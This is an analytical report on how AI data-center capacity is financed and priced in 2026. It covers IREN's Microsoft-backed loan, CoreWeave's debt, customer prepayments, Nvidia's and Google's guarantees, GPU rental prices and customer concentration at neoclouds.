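The debt is due at the end of 2031. Microsoft's contract runs for five years, and IREN planned to hand over the last of four 50 MW stages in the final quarter of 2026, so the loan ends at about the same time as Microsoft's payments. The lenders evidently did not want repayment to depend on renting five-year-old GPUs to another customer.

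Fitch rated IREN's $3.65 billion financing A and DBRS rated it A (low), both comfortably investment grade, according to w.media's *IREN closes USD 3.65bn financing for Microsoft AI infrastructure deal*. A former bitcoin miner would be very unlikely to get such ratings on its own. The lenders are relying mainly on Microsoft's promise to pay, with the GPUs as additional security.

### What IREN's 200 MW costs and earns

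Microsoft will pay IREN about $9.7 billion over five years for 200 MW of IT power. It pays 20% of the total, or about $1.94 billion, in advance, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *IREN signs USD $9.7 billion AI cloud deal with Microsoft*. IREN therefore receives the equivalent of one year's revenue from the contract before the service starts.

IREN is paying Dell $5.81 billion for the GPU servers, or $29 million per megawatt. The loan and Microsoft's prepayment cover about $5.59 billion (96%) of that, so IREN has to fund only around $220 million itself.

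The GPU loan doesn't cover the data center itself, which costs $2.8 billion to $3.2 billion at $14 million to $16 million per megawatt. IREN has to fund it with its own cash, share sales or other borrowing. The building carries more of the project's risk for IREN's shareholders, though it should also last much longer than the chips.

A rough account of the five years, based on these figures, assumes that IREN repays the loan in equal monthly payments over the contract and buys electricity at the Ward County price of five cents per kilowatt-hour for an average load of 240 MW, including cooling.

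| IREN's Microsoft project over five years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from Microsoft | $9.7 billion |
| GPU servers | $5.8 billion |
| Interest on the GPU loan | About $0.6 billion |
| Electricity | About $0.5 billion |
| Left to pay for the data center | About $2.8 billion |
| Cost of the data center | $2.8 billion to $3.2 billion |

On these assumptions, IREN roughly breaks even on the contract or falls a little short, before paying its staff or any interest on the building. It then owns a paid-off or nearly paid-off data center and many old GPUs. Most of its profit depends on what it can charge for them in the 2030s.

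The GPU lenders are much safer. Repaying them in equal monthly installments would cost IREN about $850 million a year. If IREN credits the prepayment evenly against Microsoft's bills, Microsoft will still pay about $1.55 billion a year in cash. That leaves IREN about $1.45 billion after electricity, or 1.7 times the loan payments.

IREN (2026) reports a blended interest rate of 6.00% on the debt. It also quotes an "all-in" financing cost of 3.31%, which treats Microsoft's prepayment as interest-free funding. Averaging the loan and the prepayment gives 3.9%, so IREN's figure must also depend on the timing of repayments. Borrowing the $1.94 billion prepayment at 6% instead would have cost IREN $116 million in the first year.

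Lenders charge about 9.0% interest to finance capacity sold to customers without investment-grade ratings. On $1 billion of debt, that is about $90 million a year, compared with $60 million at 6.0%.

If newcomers struggle to get capacity, a higher interest rate alone probably isn't why. If IREN had borrowed its $3.65 billion at 9%, it would have paid only about $310 million more in interest over five years, because the balance shrinks as IREN repays it. A customer with weak credit could cover that by paying about 3% more than Microsoft does.

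### CoreWeave's debt

CoreWeave borrows far more, and owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, and its net interest expense of $846 million exceeded its $709 million loss, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

CoreWeave's interest was $640 million in the second quarter, according to its *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026), up from $311 million a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). Revenue rose just as fast, and interest took about 23% of it in the third quarter of both years. Shareholders would hope to see that share fall as more clusters come into service, but it hasn't yet.

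Four times CoreWeave's quarterly interest, divided by its debt, gives an average rate of 7.2%. This falls between IREN's 6.0% and the 9.0% for weaker customers, as expected for a company that serves both stronger and weaker customers. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because CoreWeave borrowed some of the debt partway through the quarter and companies usually count interest on unfinished projects as part of the construction cost.

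The debt figure also leaves out future rent. In November 2025, CoreWeave had $34 billion of scheduled payments on leases starting between then and 2028. It will owe that rent even if the GPUs in the leased data centers earn nothing.

CoreWeave plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times the $13 billion to $13.3 billion of revenue it expects. In the third quarter, it spent $7.5 billion more than its operations brought in, and it had few good ways to raise the difference from investors. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026) puts the company's market value at $22.4 billion on the day of its results. To cover that quarter's gap with new shares, CoreWeave would have had to sell stock worth a third of its market value.

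The yield on CoreWeave's existing bonds passed 15% in October, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Investors would probably have demanded a similar yield on new unsecured bonds, which are backed only by the company's general promise to pay. CoreWeave ruled out issuing more unsecured bonds for now, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026), in which one analyst calls the company "a structurally challenged business".

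CoreWeave can still get loans backed by its chips. But lenders usually won't finance the full cost of a project, and someone has to supply the rest before the lenders advance their share.

### Why customers are becoming lenders

Customers are increasingly funding construction. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter, more than the cash its operations generated. Its chief executive, Intrator, said he expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. If it all arrives, that would more than cover a funding gap as large as the third quarter's.

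A prepayment works much like a loan that CoreWeave repays in GPU time. The prepayment doesn't count as debt, which makes the balance sheet look better, but CoreWeave still has to deliver what the customer has paid for. CoreWeave will also collect less cash from that customer later, when the GPUs are running and loan payments are due.

Both sides can gain from a prepayment because the customer can borrow at a much lower rate than the neocloud. Suppose the customer can borrow at 5%, while the neocloud would pay 15% on unsecured bonds. A $1 billion prepayment then saves the neocloud $150 million a year in interest and costs the customer $50 million, and they can split the $100 million difference through a lower price. The customer also gets its GPUs sooner, or gets them at all if construction would otherwise have stalled. In exchange, it takes on the risk that the neocloud fails before delivering.

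Customers have been prepaying a larger share of the bill. Microsoft's prepayment covered about a third of the cost of IREN's chips. Recent IREN customers paid 45% to 55% up front, according to The Energy Mag. The newer customers may have weaker credit, or GPUs may be scarce enough for IREN to ask for more.

Half the chip cost for a project the size of IREN's would be about $2.9 billion. Microsoft can pay that from a few weeks of cash flow, but a new AI developer would have to raise it from investors before training anything on the cluster.

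### What Nvidia supplies

Nvidia helps its customers afford the chips it sells them. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for its customers other than the tech giants.

The simplest help is equity. Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in January 2026 and in March agreed to invest $2 billion in Nebius. Its investments and commitments in AI cloud companies total more than $7 billion. Equity is useful because a neocloud doesn't have to repay it and lenders want to see someone else's money at risk before their own.

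The investments are small compared with the orders they support. Nvidia says it is helping CoreWeave build more than 5 GW of AI data centers by 2030. Even if that figure is gross power and only 3.1 GW reaches the computers, the servers would cost about $90 billion at IREN's price.

Nvidia's purchase commitments probably matter more. Under its AI cloud agreements, a neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia promises to rent some of the capacity. Nvidia (2026) disclosed $36 billion of these promises at the end of July. The payments start in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027 and peak at $8 billion the year after.

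Suppose a neocloud builds a cluster that could earn $1 billion a year, and Nvidia has promised to rent $400 million of it. A bank can lend against the $400 million even though no outside customer has signed. If the neocloud finds customers willing to pay more, it can take the capacity back from Nvidia and sell it to them. Nvidia's obligation then shrinks, and Nvidia gets a share of the revenue if the deal meets certain criteria. If no customers come, Nvidia pays and uses the GPUs for its own research.

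Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August that in these deals "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again through the rental revenue. She said that banks still judge each deal for themselves and that Nvidia makes no loans, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*. Both can be true, but Nvidia's promise makes the deal a bank is judging very different.

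CoreWeave has had a version of this arrangement since September 2025, when Nvidia agreed to buy any capacity CoreWeave hasn't sold to other customers through April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia has separately committed to buy about $29 billion of cloud services for its own use, to support its models and autonomous vehicle software.

Nvidia also guarantees the data center leases of certain AI cloud companies. If they default, Nvidia will pay the landlords, up to a total of $3.5 billion. The companies have put $712 million in escrow to cover some of that risk.

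In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to a much larger guarantee for OpenAI, covering up to $105 billion of lease and power payments at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which the developer SB Energy is building with about 4.25 GW of IT power. Spread over the 20-year leases, the maximum comes to about $103 per kilowatt a month. Neoclouds pay $90 to $153 for the former mining sites described earlier, so the guarantee seems to cover a large share of a normal rent, though Nvidia stresses that it does not cover everything.

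The guarantee starts in stages as leases begin, with the first stage due in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. Kress later clarified that the guarantee depends on financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment being under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). It ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. The guarantee gets OpenAI better terms on the building, and in return the campus will use Nvidia's AI systems almost exclusively.

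The widely quoted total of $170 billion for neoclouds is misleading. It combines $7 billion of equity with $164.5 billion of commitments and guarantees, $105 billion of which is for OpenAI's campus.

| Nvidia's support, July and August 2026 | Amount | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for leases in Ohio | $105 billion | OpenAI, and SB Energy as landlord |
| AI cloud agreements | $36 billion | Neoclouds |
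| Leases Nvidia has signed and expects to pass on | $20 billion | Third parties it does not name |
| Guarantees for AI clouds' leases | $3.5 billion | Neoclouds |
| Equity in AI clouds | Over $7 billion | Neoclouds, including CoreWeave and Nebius |

Less than $50 billion of this is clearly for neoclouds. That is still roughly as much as CoreWeave's entire debt, but the biggest beneficiary by far is a developer that was already at the frontier.

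### What Nvidia gains

The obvious return for Nvidia is more sales. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it sold $60.1 billion of data center products to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to other customers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to hyperscalers had grown by about 70% in a year, while sales to other customers had nearly tripled.

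Nvidia has good reason to want neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius to grow. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and can shift work to them if Nvidia raises its prices, while CoreWeave and Nebius have built their businesses around Nvidia's chips and have no comparable alternative. Nvidia would also have much less bargaining power over prices if it had only five large buyers.

Nvidia also supports its customers less visibly, by giving them longer to pay. Tunguz (2026) points out that they took an average of 60 days to pay in Nvidia's July quarter, up from 45. At that quarter's sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion in additional credit. Some of that credit may have gone to hyperscalers rather than smaller buyers.

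Critics call this circular financing because some of Nvidia's money comes back to it as revenue. Kress replies that demand is real and that Nvidia could redirect the equipment if a customer's plans changed. The recent growth in neoclouds' revenue supports her claim about demand. Nvidia can quickly find another user for the equipment if one neocloud fails while GPUs are scarce, but if many customers cut back together, it would lose sales and have to honour its promises at the same time.

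Investors have noticed that risk. When reports in July suggested that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for OpenAI, the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the sum insured. That is still low for almost any company, but one proposed deal was enough to double it. If Nvidia keeps guaranteeing other companies' obligations, its own credit will eventually weaken.

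### Google's guarantees for Fluidstack

Google has done something similar for Fluidstack, a young private neocloud that lacks the credit to persuade a bank to finance a billion-dollar building based on its rent. The landlord borrows the money in these deals, so Google promises the landlord that it will cover the rent, up to an agreed limit, if Fluidstack stops paying.

In 2025, Google agreed to guarantee about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, a little under half of the $6.7 billion that Fluidstack has contracted to pay over ten years. Google received warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) that could give it about 14% of TeraWulf. In a similar deal with Cipher Mining, another bitcoin miner, Google guaranteed $1.4 billion of about $3 billion in rent and received warrants for about 5.4% of the company.

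TeraWulf then borrowed $3.2 billion to build at Lake Mariner, and Cipher first borrowed $1.4 billion for its own site. The loans match Google's guarantees, so investors were apparently willing to lend only as much as Google had promised to cover.

Google can profit from the warrants if the miners succeed in their new business. It also sells access to its own AI chips, called TPUs, and can place them with operators such as Fluidstack instead of building everything itself. By the test of independence set out earlier, a developer that trains in these buildings still depends on a hyperscaler's money, even though its landlord is a former bitcoin miner and its cloud provider is a startup.

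### Do lenders steer capacity to buyers with strong credit?

The deals so far suggest that they do, and that the price of borrowing rises as the company behind the payments gets weaker.

| What the money pays for | Who stands behind it | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| IREN's GPUs for Microsoft | Microsoft | 6.0% |
| Cipher's building for Fluidstack | Fluidstack, with Google covering about half the rent | 7.125% |
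| TeraWulf's buildings for Fluidstack | Fluidstack, with Google covering about half the rent | 7.75% |
| Capacity for customers without investment-grade ratings | The customers | About 9.0% |
| CoreWeave's general spending | CoreWeave alone | Over 15% (market yield, October 2026) |

These loans also differ in other ways. Some are backed by chips and others by buildings, the landlords borrowed in late 2025 and IREN in mid-2026, and a yield in a falling bond market is not the same as the rate on a new loan. The differences between neighbouring rows may therefore not mean much, but the difference between the first and last rows is too large for these factors to explain.

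But the table also contains evidence against a strict version of the claim. A developer with a poor credit rating can still secure capacity if it can find a sponsor or enough cash. Lenders finance capacity for weaker customers at about 9%, and as the IREN example showed, the extra interest would add only a few percent to the price. OpenAI has secured a campus of more than 4 GW even though it still lacks the credit rating that would end Nvidia's guarantee.

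Cash up front is the harder requirement. A new developer that can't offer lenders its own credit, as a hyperscaler can, or Nvidia's, as OpenAI can, has to prepay a large part of the chip cost. For 200 MW, that prepayment could be close to $3 billion. Only a few new AI companies raise that much from investors.

The loan also makes it hard to change customers later. IREN's lenders set their terms based on Microsoft's payments and would be unlikely to let IREN give the same GPUs to a startup halfway through, even at a higher price. Capacity financed this way is committed for about five years, longer than most of the chips will remain near the frontier.

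Nvidia's AI cloud agreements are the most promising way around this, because they let a neocloud build before it has a customer with good credit. The neocloud can then rent the GPUs to smaller companies for shorter periods, with Nvidia covering the minimum the bank needs. At the price Microsoft pays IREN, the $8 billion Nvidia has promised for the peak year would rent about 820 MW of IT power. Since Nvidia promises to take only part of each cluster, the agreements could make more capacity possible than that.

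However, the neocloud doesn't have to rent that capacity to a newcomer. The agreements let it sell to whoever pays the most, which may well be OpenAI or Microsoft. Nvidia also has an interest in more companies buying its chips, but that doesn't necessarily mean more companies developing frontier AI. For example, Nvidia presumably counts the GPUs that IREN buys for Microsoft as sales outside the hyperscalers, although Microsoft will use all of them.

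Nvidia may also become less generous with its support. In October 2026 it was in talks to support Firmus, an Australian AI infrastructure company that had tried and failed to list its shares (Dina, 2026, *Huang*). By mid-November Nvidia had ousted Huang, who had championed these deals, and made Kress interim chief executive. The Wall Street Journal reported that she was expected to rein in the company's financing, and that Huang had already begun to pull back before he left (Dina, 2026, *‘I don’t even need you guys’*). Because OpenAI's guarantee is already signed, any cutback would mainly affect neoclouds and developers that have not yet asked for support.

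## What does the capacity cost, and who can afford to sign?

A new lab needs cash for a prepayment before it gets any GPUs, and then it has to keep paying rent. How much it pays depends mostly on when it signs and how long it commits. Microsoft pays IREN $9.7 million a year for each megawatt of IT power under a five-year contract. CoreWeave charges about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months.

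### What a buyer agrees to

A long contract fixes the rent, which protects the buyer if prices rise but also leaves it paying for old chips. A lab that signed a five-year contract for H100s in 2023 will still be paying for them in 2028.

Take-or-pay makes a long contract riskier for a small lab than for a hyperscaler. Microsoft can move spare GPUs to other work if it overestimates demand for one product. A lab with a single model has no other work for its GPUs, and it owes the rent even if nobody uses the model.

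Most sellers now want some of the money early. About 70% of the deals Nebius signed in the second quarter of 2026 included payment up front, according to the earnings call transcript in 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026). Sellers usually credit a prepayment against later bills, so it affects the timing of a lab's payments more than the total, but paying early is still a problem for a startup that raises its money in stages.

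Google negotiated strong protection against late delivery in its contract with SpaceX. SpaceX had until 30 September 2026, plus a month's grace, to deliver about 110,000 GPUs, according to the SpaceX filing quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026). If SpaceX hadn't delivered them all by the end of the grace period, Google could end the contract immediately or keep the GPUs it had and pay proportionally less.

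Either side can leave Google's contract with 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, so the contract binds them only until about the end of March 2027. IREN's contract with Microsoft is much firmer. Microsoft's standard purchase terms let it cancel without giving a reason, but Cape Fear Advisors found that the IREN agreement excludes that clause. IREN's lenders probably would not have financed the GPUs against payments that Microsoft could stop at will.

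Large buyers also get options to extend. Microsoft can expand its $17.4 billion Vineland contract with Nebius to about $19.4 billion, and Meta's deal with Nebius includes a $15 billion option tied to capacity that Nebius hasn't sold to others, according to measuredai. A right to resell instead lets a buyer sublet GPUs it no longer needs. It would be most useful to a new lab, which is least able to predict what it will need in three years.

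### Prices by length of commitment

Cape Fear Advisors collected most of the prices below from company disclosures and calculated the five-year rates from contract values and capacity. The Nebius prices come from the company's August call.

| Seller and buyer | How long the buyer commits | Price per megawatt-year | Date | Power basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, short contracts | 3 to 6 months | About $40 million | Signed in the third quarter of 2026 | Undisclosed |
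| Nebius, short contracts | Up to 6 months | $40 million to $50 million, sometimes more | In negotiation, August 2026 | Not stated |
| SpaceX to Anthropic and Google | 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22 million to $50 million (HSBC estimate) | Signed in May and June 2026 | Not stated |
| Nebius, main AI cloud | 1 to 3 years | $20 million to $25 million | Second quarter of 2026 | Not stated |
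| IREN, recent customers | 3 years | Over $20 million, with talks at about $25 million | August 2026 | IT |
| IREN to Nvidia | 5 years | $18.2 million to $18.7 million | Calculated in October 2026 | IT, converted from gross |
| Nscale, average | 5 years or more | $13.45 million | Calculated in October 2026 | Not stated |
| IREN to Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7 million | Signed in November 2025 | IT |

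Buyers pay higher prices for shorter commitments, and the highest price is about four times the lowest. Part of the difference compensates the seller for risk. When a six-month contract ends, the seller has to find another customer at the prevailing GPU price, while its own debt and leases run for years.

HSBC estimates that hyperscalers earn $17 million to $18 million per megawatt-year from their own customers, partly by selling on shorter terms. Microsoft pays IREN little more than half of that. A buyer with enough credit to commit for five years can profit from the difference even if it doesn't need all the GPUs.

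### Why the gap is smaller than it looks

Much of the apparent discount for a five-year commitment comes from when the contract was signed. IREN told investors in August 2026 that its three-year prices had risen about 125% since November 2025 and its five-year prices about 70%. If recent three-year contracts pay $20 million, the equivalent price in November was about $9 million. Microsoft signed its five-year contract that month at $9.7 million, so it apparently got no discount for the longer term.

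Adding 70% to Microsoft's rate gives about $16.5 million for a five-year contract in August. On that estimate, a three-year buyer paid about a fifth more than a five-year buyer signing at the same time. Microsoft's main advantage was signing before prices doubled.

Chip type also affects the price. Under SpaceX's two large contracts as originally agreed, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs and Google $920 million for about 110,000, according to Fortune (2026). That is $5.27 an hour per GPU for Anthropic and $11.46 for Google. Both can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's share included many older chips, including about 50,000 H200s. It also included Colossus 1, a data center that SpaceX had struggled to connect to its other sites because of delays and mismatched chips, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

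The $5.27 rate applies only to Anthropic's smaller deal with SpaceX from May. Anthropic is now due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered everything in the contract, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026).

The effect of the buyer's credit on price is harder to isolate. IREN pays higher interest on capacity for weaker customers, but that explains a few percent of the price at most. Nvidia has excellent credit and still pays IREN nearly twice Microsoft's rate. But Nvidia also received rights to buy IREN shares, worth $793 million, in connection with supplying GPUs. If those rights count as a discount, Nvidia's price falls to about $14 million.

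Nobody outside CoreWeave knows how it counts the megawatts in its figure of $40 million per megawatt. If it counts IT power, the price would be about $25 million per gross megawatt, using IREN's ratio of 1.6 gross megawatts to one IT megawatt. At the same ratio, Microsoft's $9.7 million would become $6.1 million.

Converting these prices to GPU-hours allows a check against rental rates. At 142 kW for a rack of 72 GB300s, 100 MW of IT power can run about 50,000 GPUs. A price of $40 million per megawatt-year therefore works out to about $9 per GPU-hour, $20 million to about $4.50, and Microsoft's rate to about $2.20. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B300, a chip of the same generation, rented for $10.85 an hour in late November 2026. That would be $48 million per megawatt-year, within the range Nebius gave for short contracts.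 So the short-term prices look real, and they probably refer to something close to IT power.

### A new lab that wants 100 MW

Suppose a new lab wants 100 MW of IT power, half of what IREN is building for Microsoft. IREN's chips cost $29 million per megawatt, and its recent customers have prepaid about half of that, so the lab would owe about $1.45 billion before it could train anything.

| | Five years at Microsoft's rate | Three years at $20 million |
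|---|---|---|
| Rent per year, 100 MW | $0.97 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Total rent, 100 MW | $4.85 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Prepayment at half the chip cost, 100 MW | $1.45 billion | $1.45 billion |
| Total rent, 1 GW | $48.5 billion | $60 billion |
| Prepayment at half the chip cost, 1 GW | $14.5 billion | $14.5 billion |

At these rates the lab would pay $1.15 billion more for the three-year contract and get two fewer years of computing. But Microsoft's rate is a 2025 price, and a new lab almost certainly couldn't get it now. Five years at the estimated August price of $16.5 million would cost $8.25 billion, so the three-year contract would be the smaller commitment, and it would end before the chips are five years old.

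If the seller credits the prepayment evenly over three years, the lab's yearly bill falls from $2.0 billion to about $1.5 billion. The lab still has to pay nearly $3 billion, not counting staff costs, by the end of its first year of service.

Reflection, a startup that builds open-source models, gives some idea of what a well-funded young lab can afford. Its most recent valuation was $25 billion, according to Quartz (2026). A lab worth that much would raise $2.5 billion to $5 billion by selling 10% to 20% of itself, a common range for a startup funding round. That would cover the prepayment for 100 MW and perhaps the first year or two of rent, if the lab spent very little on anything else.

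Such a round would not raise nearly enough to pay for a gigawatt. The $14.5 billion prepayment alone is three to six times what it would bring in. To cover the prepayment by selling shares at that valuation, the company would have to give up well over a third of its equity, and it would still owe more than $45 billion in rent.

A sponsor could cover the difference, and Nvidia already backs Reflection. Parekh notes that Nvidia brought Huang back in late November, so the company may not retreat from this kind of financing as the press expected it to under Kress. Still, a lab that relies on Nvidia for this financing needs Nvidia's approval as well as its own investors'.

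### Rents in 2026

Prices for reserved H100s were already rising before the year's sharpest increases. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price on one-year terms at about $1.95 an hour in May 2025 and $2.65 in May 2026, a 36% increase for a three-year-old chip.

Sellers then raised prices several times between June and October. Nebius increased its on-demand rates, the hourly rates for unreserved GPUs, by about 30% on 1 June. Amazon raised prices for blocks of GPUs by 20% from 1 July, according to 潘's *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*, which cites an article in The Information. CoreWeave raised prices by about 25% across its GPU types in July. Nebius raised on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by another 17% to 21% in October, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026). Nebius customers whose GPUs rose in price both times were then paying over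 50% more than in May.

CoreWeave's older chips were also renting at prices last seen years earlier, Intrator said in August, according to Fortune. CoreWeave renewed contracts for some A100s, the generation before the H100, for three years at about the price it would normally charge for a one-year term. Around the same time, Nebius held its first auction of capacity, and the winning price was 15% above the most it had previously charged for Blackwell chips.

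Buyers without reserved capacity were hurt most. They paid each increase as it came, and The Information reported that clouds might also be steering servers towards large customers, leaving fewer for everyone else. The B200's market price rose 48% between late August and late November, to $9.07 an hour, according to Ornn price index figures cited by Parekh. For a startup renting 1,000 B200s around the clock, the monthly bill would have risen from about $4.5 million to $6.6 million in those three months, while Microsoft's payments to IREN stayed the same.

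Prices then fell in November but stayed above where they started. In Ornn's index, the B300 was down 24% from its mid-October peak and the H200 was down 16% from early November. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers pay. It also began offering the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic reportedly won't renew, with availability in early 2027. It priced them at about $5 an hour when the market price was $6.53.

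According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), SpaceX CEO Elon Musk said the company's average GPU rental price was still rising. He said deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk has GPUs to rent out, so his account needs some caution, but it is plausible because a small cluster is easier to replace than a very large one.

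Exact price levels are less reliable than the direction. In mid-October one index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Ornn's H200 price a month later was more than twice either H100 transaction figure above. An H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, which can't account for a gap that large. The indices probably cover different kinds of rental.

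### Do short contracts let small buyers in?

Nebius signed four contracts in the second quarter that averaged more than $1 billion. The buyers were Reflection, the Canadian model developer Cohere, another new American lab and a trading firm. Nebius says it could have sold all of its 2027 capacity on similar terms but is holding some back for short contracts, which pay more. That reserved capacity is useful to a startup that has just raised money and doesn't want to wait until 2028.

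A lab can also avoid the large deposit on a long contract by signing a short one. Three months on 100 MW at CoreWeave's short-term price would cost $1 billion. Even if the lab had to pay all of that in advance, it would be less than the $1.45 billion deposit on a three-year contract for the same capacity. A lab with one good idea could therefore rent about 50,000 GPUs for a single large training run and then return them. This would be an expensive way to work, since labs also need GPUs for experiments before a big run and for serving users afterwards.

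Reflection used a contract with an early exit to get more compute than it could safely have committed to buy. It agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 for GB300s and other hardware, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The full term would cost $6.3 billion, a quarter of Reflection's valuation. But either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so from then on Reflection is committed to only about $450 million at any time. The same clause lets SpaceX take the GPUs back if someone offers more.

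These deals are small by frontier standards. At $20 million to $25 million per megawatt-year, $1 billion buys at most 50 MW for one year, or as little as 13 MW for three years. If Reflection pays SpaceX the same hourly rate as Google does, its $150 million a month covers about 18,000 GPUs, or roughly 35 MW. Musk's cheaper deployments of 5,000 GPUs would use about 10 MW.

Nobody is offering a gigawatt for three months. It would cost $10 billion at CoreWeave's short-term price, and CoreWeave had only about 1.7 GW running in September, most of it for customers on multi-year contracts. So a buyer without a hyperscaler's cash flow or someone else's guarantee can get tens of megawatts, or perhaps 100 MW if it is a lab that investors really like.

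Cheaper rents may help in 2027. JPMorgan expects shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million, and new American rules that stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia could free up more. But sellers base the prepayment on what the chips cost them, and chip prices haven't fallen with rents. The Information reports that one buyer expects to pay about $7 million for a Vera Rubin rack. At 220 kW a rack, that is about $32 million per megawatt, slightly more than IREN paid Dell. A lab wanting 100 MW of the new chips would still need about $1.6 billion up front, unless a glut forced sellers to ask for less.

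## Who uses the capacity they build?

CoreWeave, Crusoe and their competitors have committed most of the capacity they build to a few large customers, mainly Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and, more recently, Anthropic. A much smaller buyer can still rent tens of megawatts if it can pay for them. Exactly how much each large customer uses is hard to determine, because company filings give customers' shares of revenue without naming them, and some customers rent the chips out to others.

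### Customer shares at CoreWeave and Nebius

CoreWeave discloses the share of revenue from each customer that accounts for 10% or more, using letters instead of names. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects these shares from the filings. In the quarter to September 2026, Customer B made up 30% of CoreWeave's revenue (about $1.1 billion) and Customer A made up 24% (about $880 million). No other customer reached 10%. A year earlier, only one customer reached 10%, and it made up 67% of revenue.

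Nebius's largest customer accounted for 33% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $324 million of the $981 million total reported in Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026).

CoreWeave's filing attributes 67% of revenue in the 2025 quarter and 24% in the 2026 quarter to "Customer A", but CoreWeave cautions that a letter may stand for a different customer from one period to the next. Customer A paid about $915 million in the 2025 quarter and about $880 million in the 2026 quarter. If this was the same company, its spending hardly changed, and its share fell because revenue from everyone else rose from $450 million to almost $2.8 billion. If it wasn't, the 2025 Customer A may now be Customer B, or may have dropped below 10% of revenue.

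Other disclosures narrow the candidates. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), and a second customer for 15%. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) said it expected OpenAI and Meta to be significant customers. OpenAI has agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $22.4 billion. Spread evenly over about five and a half years, that would be roughly $1 billion a quarter, close to what Customer B paid. OpenAI is therefore a plausible candidate for one of the two customers identified by letter, but this is only a guess because these contracts start in stages.

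### A concentration index

A common way to measure concentration is to square each customer's percentage share and add up the results. A company with one customer scores 10,000, and a company with a hundred equal customers scores 100.

For CoreWeave's latest quarter, the two disclosed customer shares contribute 30² + 24² = 1,476 to the index. The other 46% of revenue adds almost nothing if it comes from hundreds of tiny customers. Because each of those customers must be below the 10% line, the most they can add is about 436, with four at just under 10% and one at about 6%. The index is therefore at most about 1,912.

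Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal customers that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

| Period | Disclosed shares | Index | Equivalent number of equal customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2024 | 62%, 15% | 4,069 to 4,278 | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| First quarter 2025 | 72% | 5,184 to 5,448 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 67% | 4,489 to 4,798 | 2.1 to 2.2 |
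| First quarter 2026 | 45%, 20% | 2,425 to 2,750 | 3.6 to 4.1 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 36%, 26%, 10% | 2,072 to 2,336 | 4.3 to 4.8 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 30%, 24% | 1,476 to 1,912 | 5.2 to 6.8 |

In a year, CoreWeave has gone from the equivalent of about two equal-sized customers to five to seven. For Nebius, the 33% share alone gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 1,089.

### What the lower index means

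CoreWeave's lenders and shareholders are now less exposed to the loss of any one customer. Losing the largest would remove less than a third of the company's revenue, compared with two thirds in 2025. By November 2025, no customer made up more than 35% of the backlog, down from 85% at the start of that year, according to Alpha Spread.

CoreWeave's quarterly revenue rose by $2.3 billion over the year, but about 90% of the increase came from existing customers, so new ones brought in only about $230 million, or 6% of the latest quarter's revenue. This growth is weak evidence that new organisations are getting compute.

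The index also doesn't account for who the customers are. Suppose Microsoft rents GPUs from CoreWeave for OpenAI to use, and OpenAI then contracts directly with CoreWeave for the next batch. CoreWeave's index falls because it now has two large customers instead of one, but OpenAI is training on all the chips. This is plausible because Microsoft has long been one of OpenAI's main suppliers of compute.

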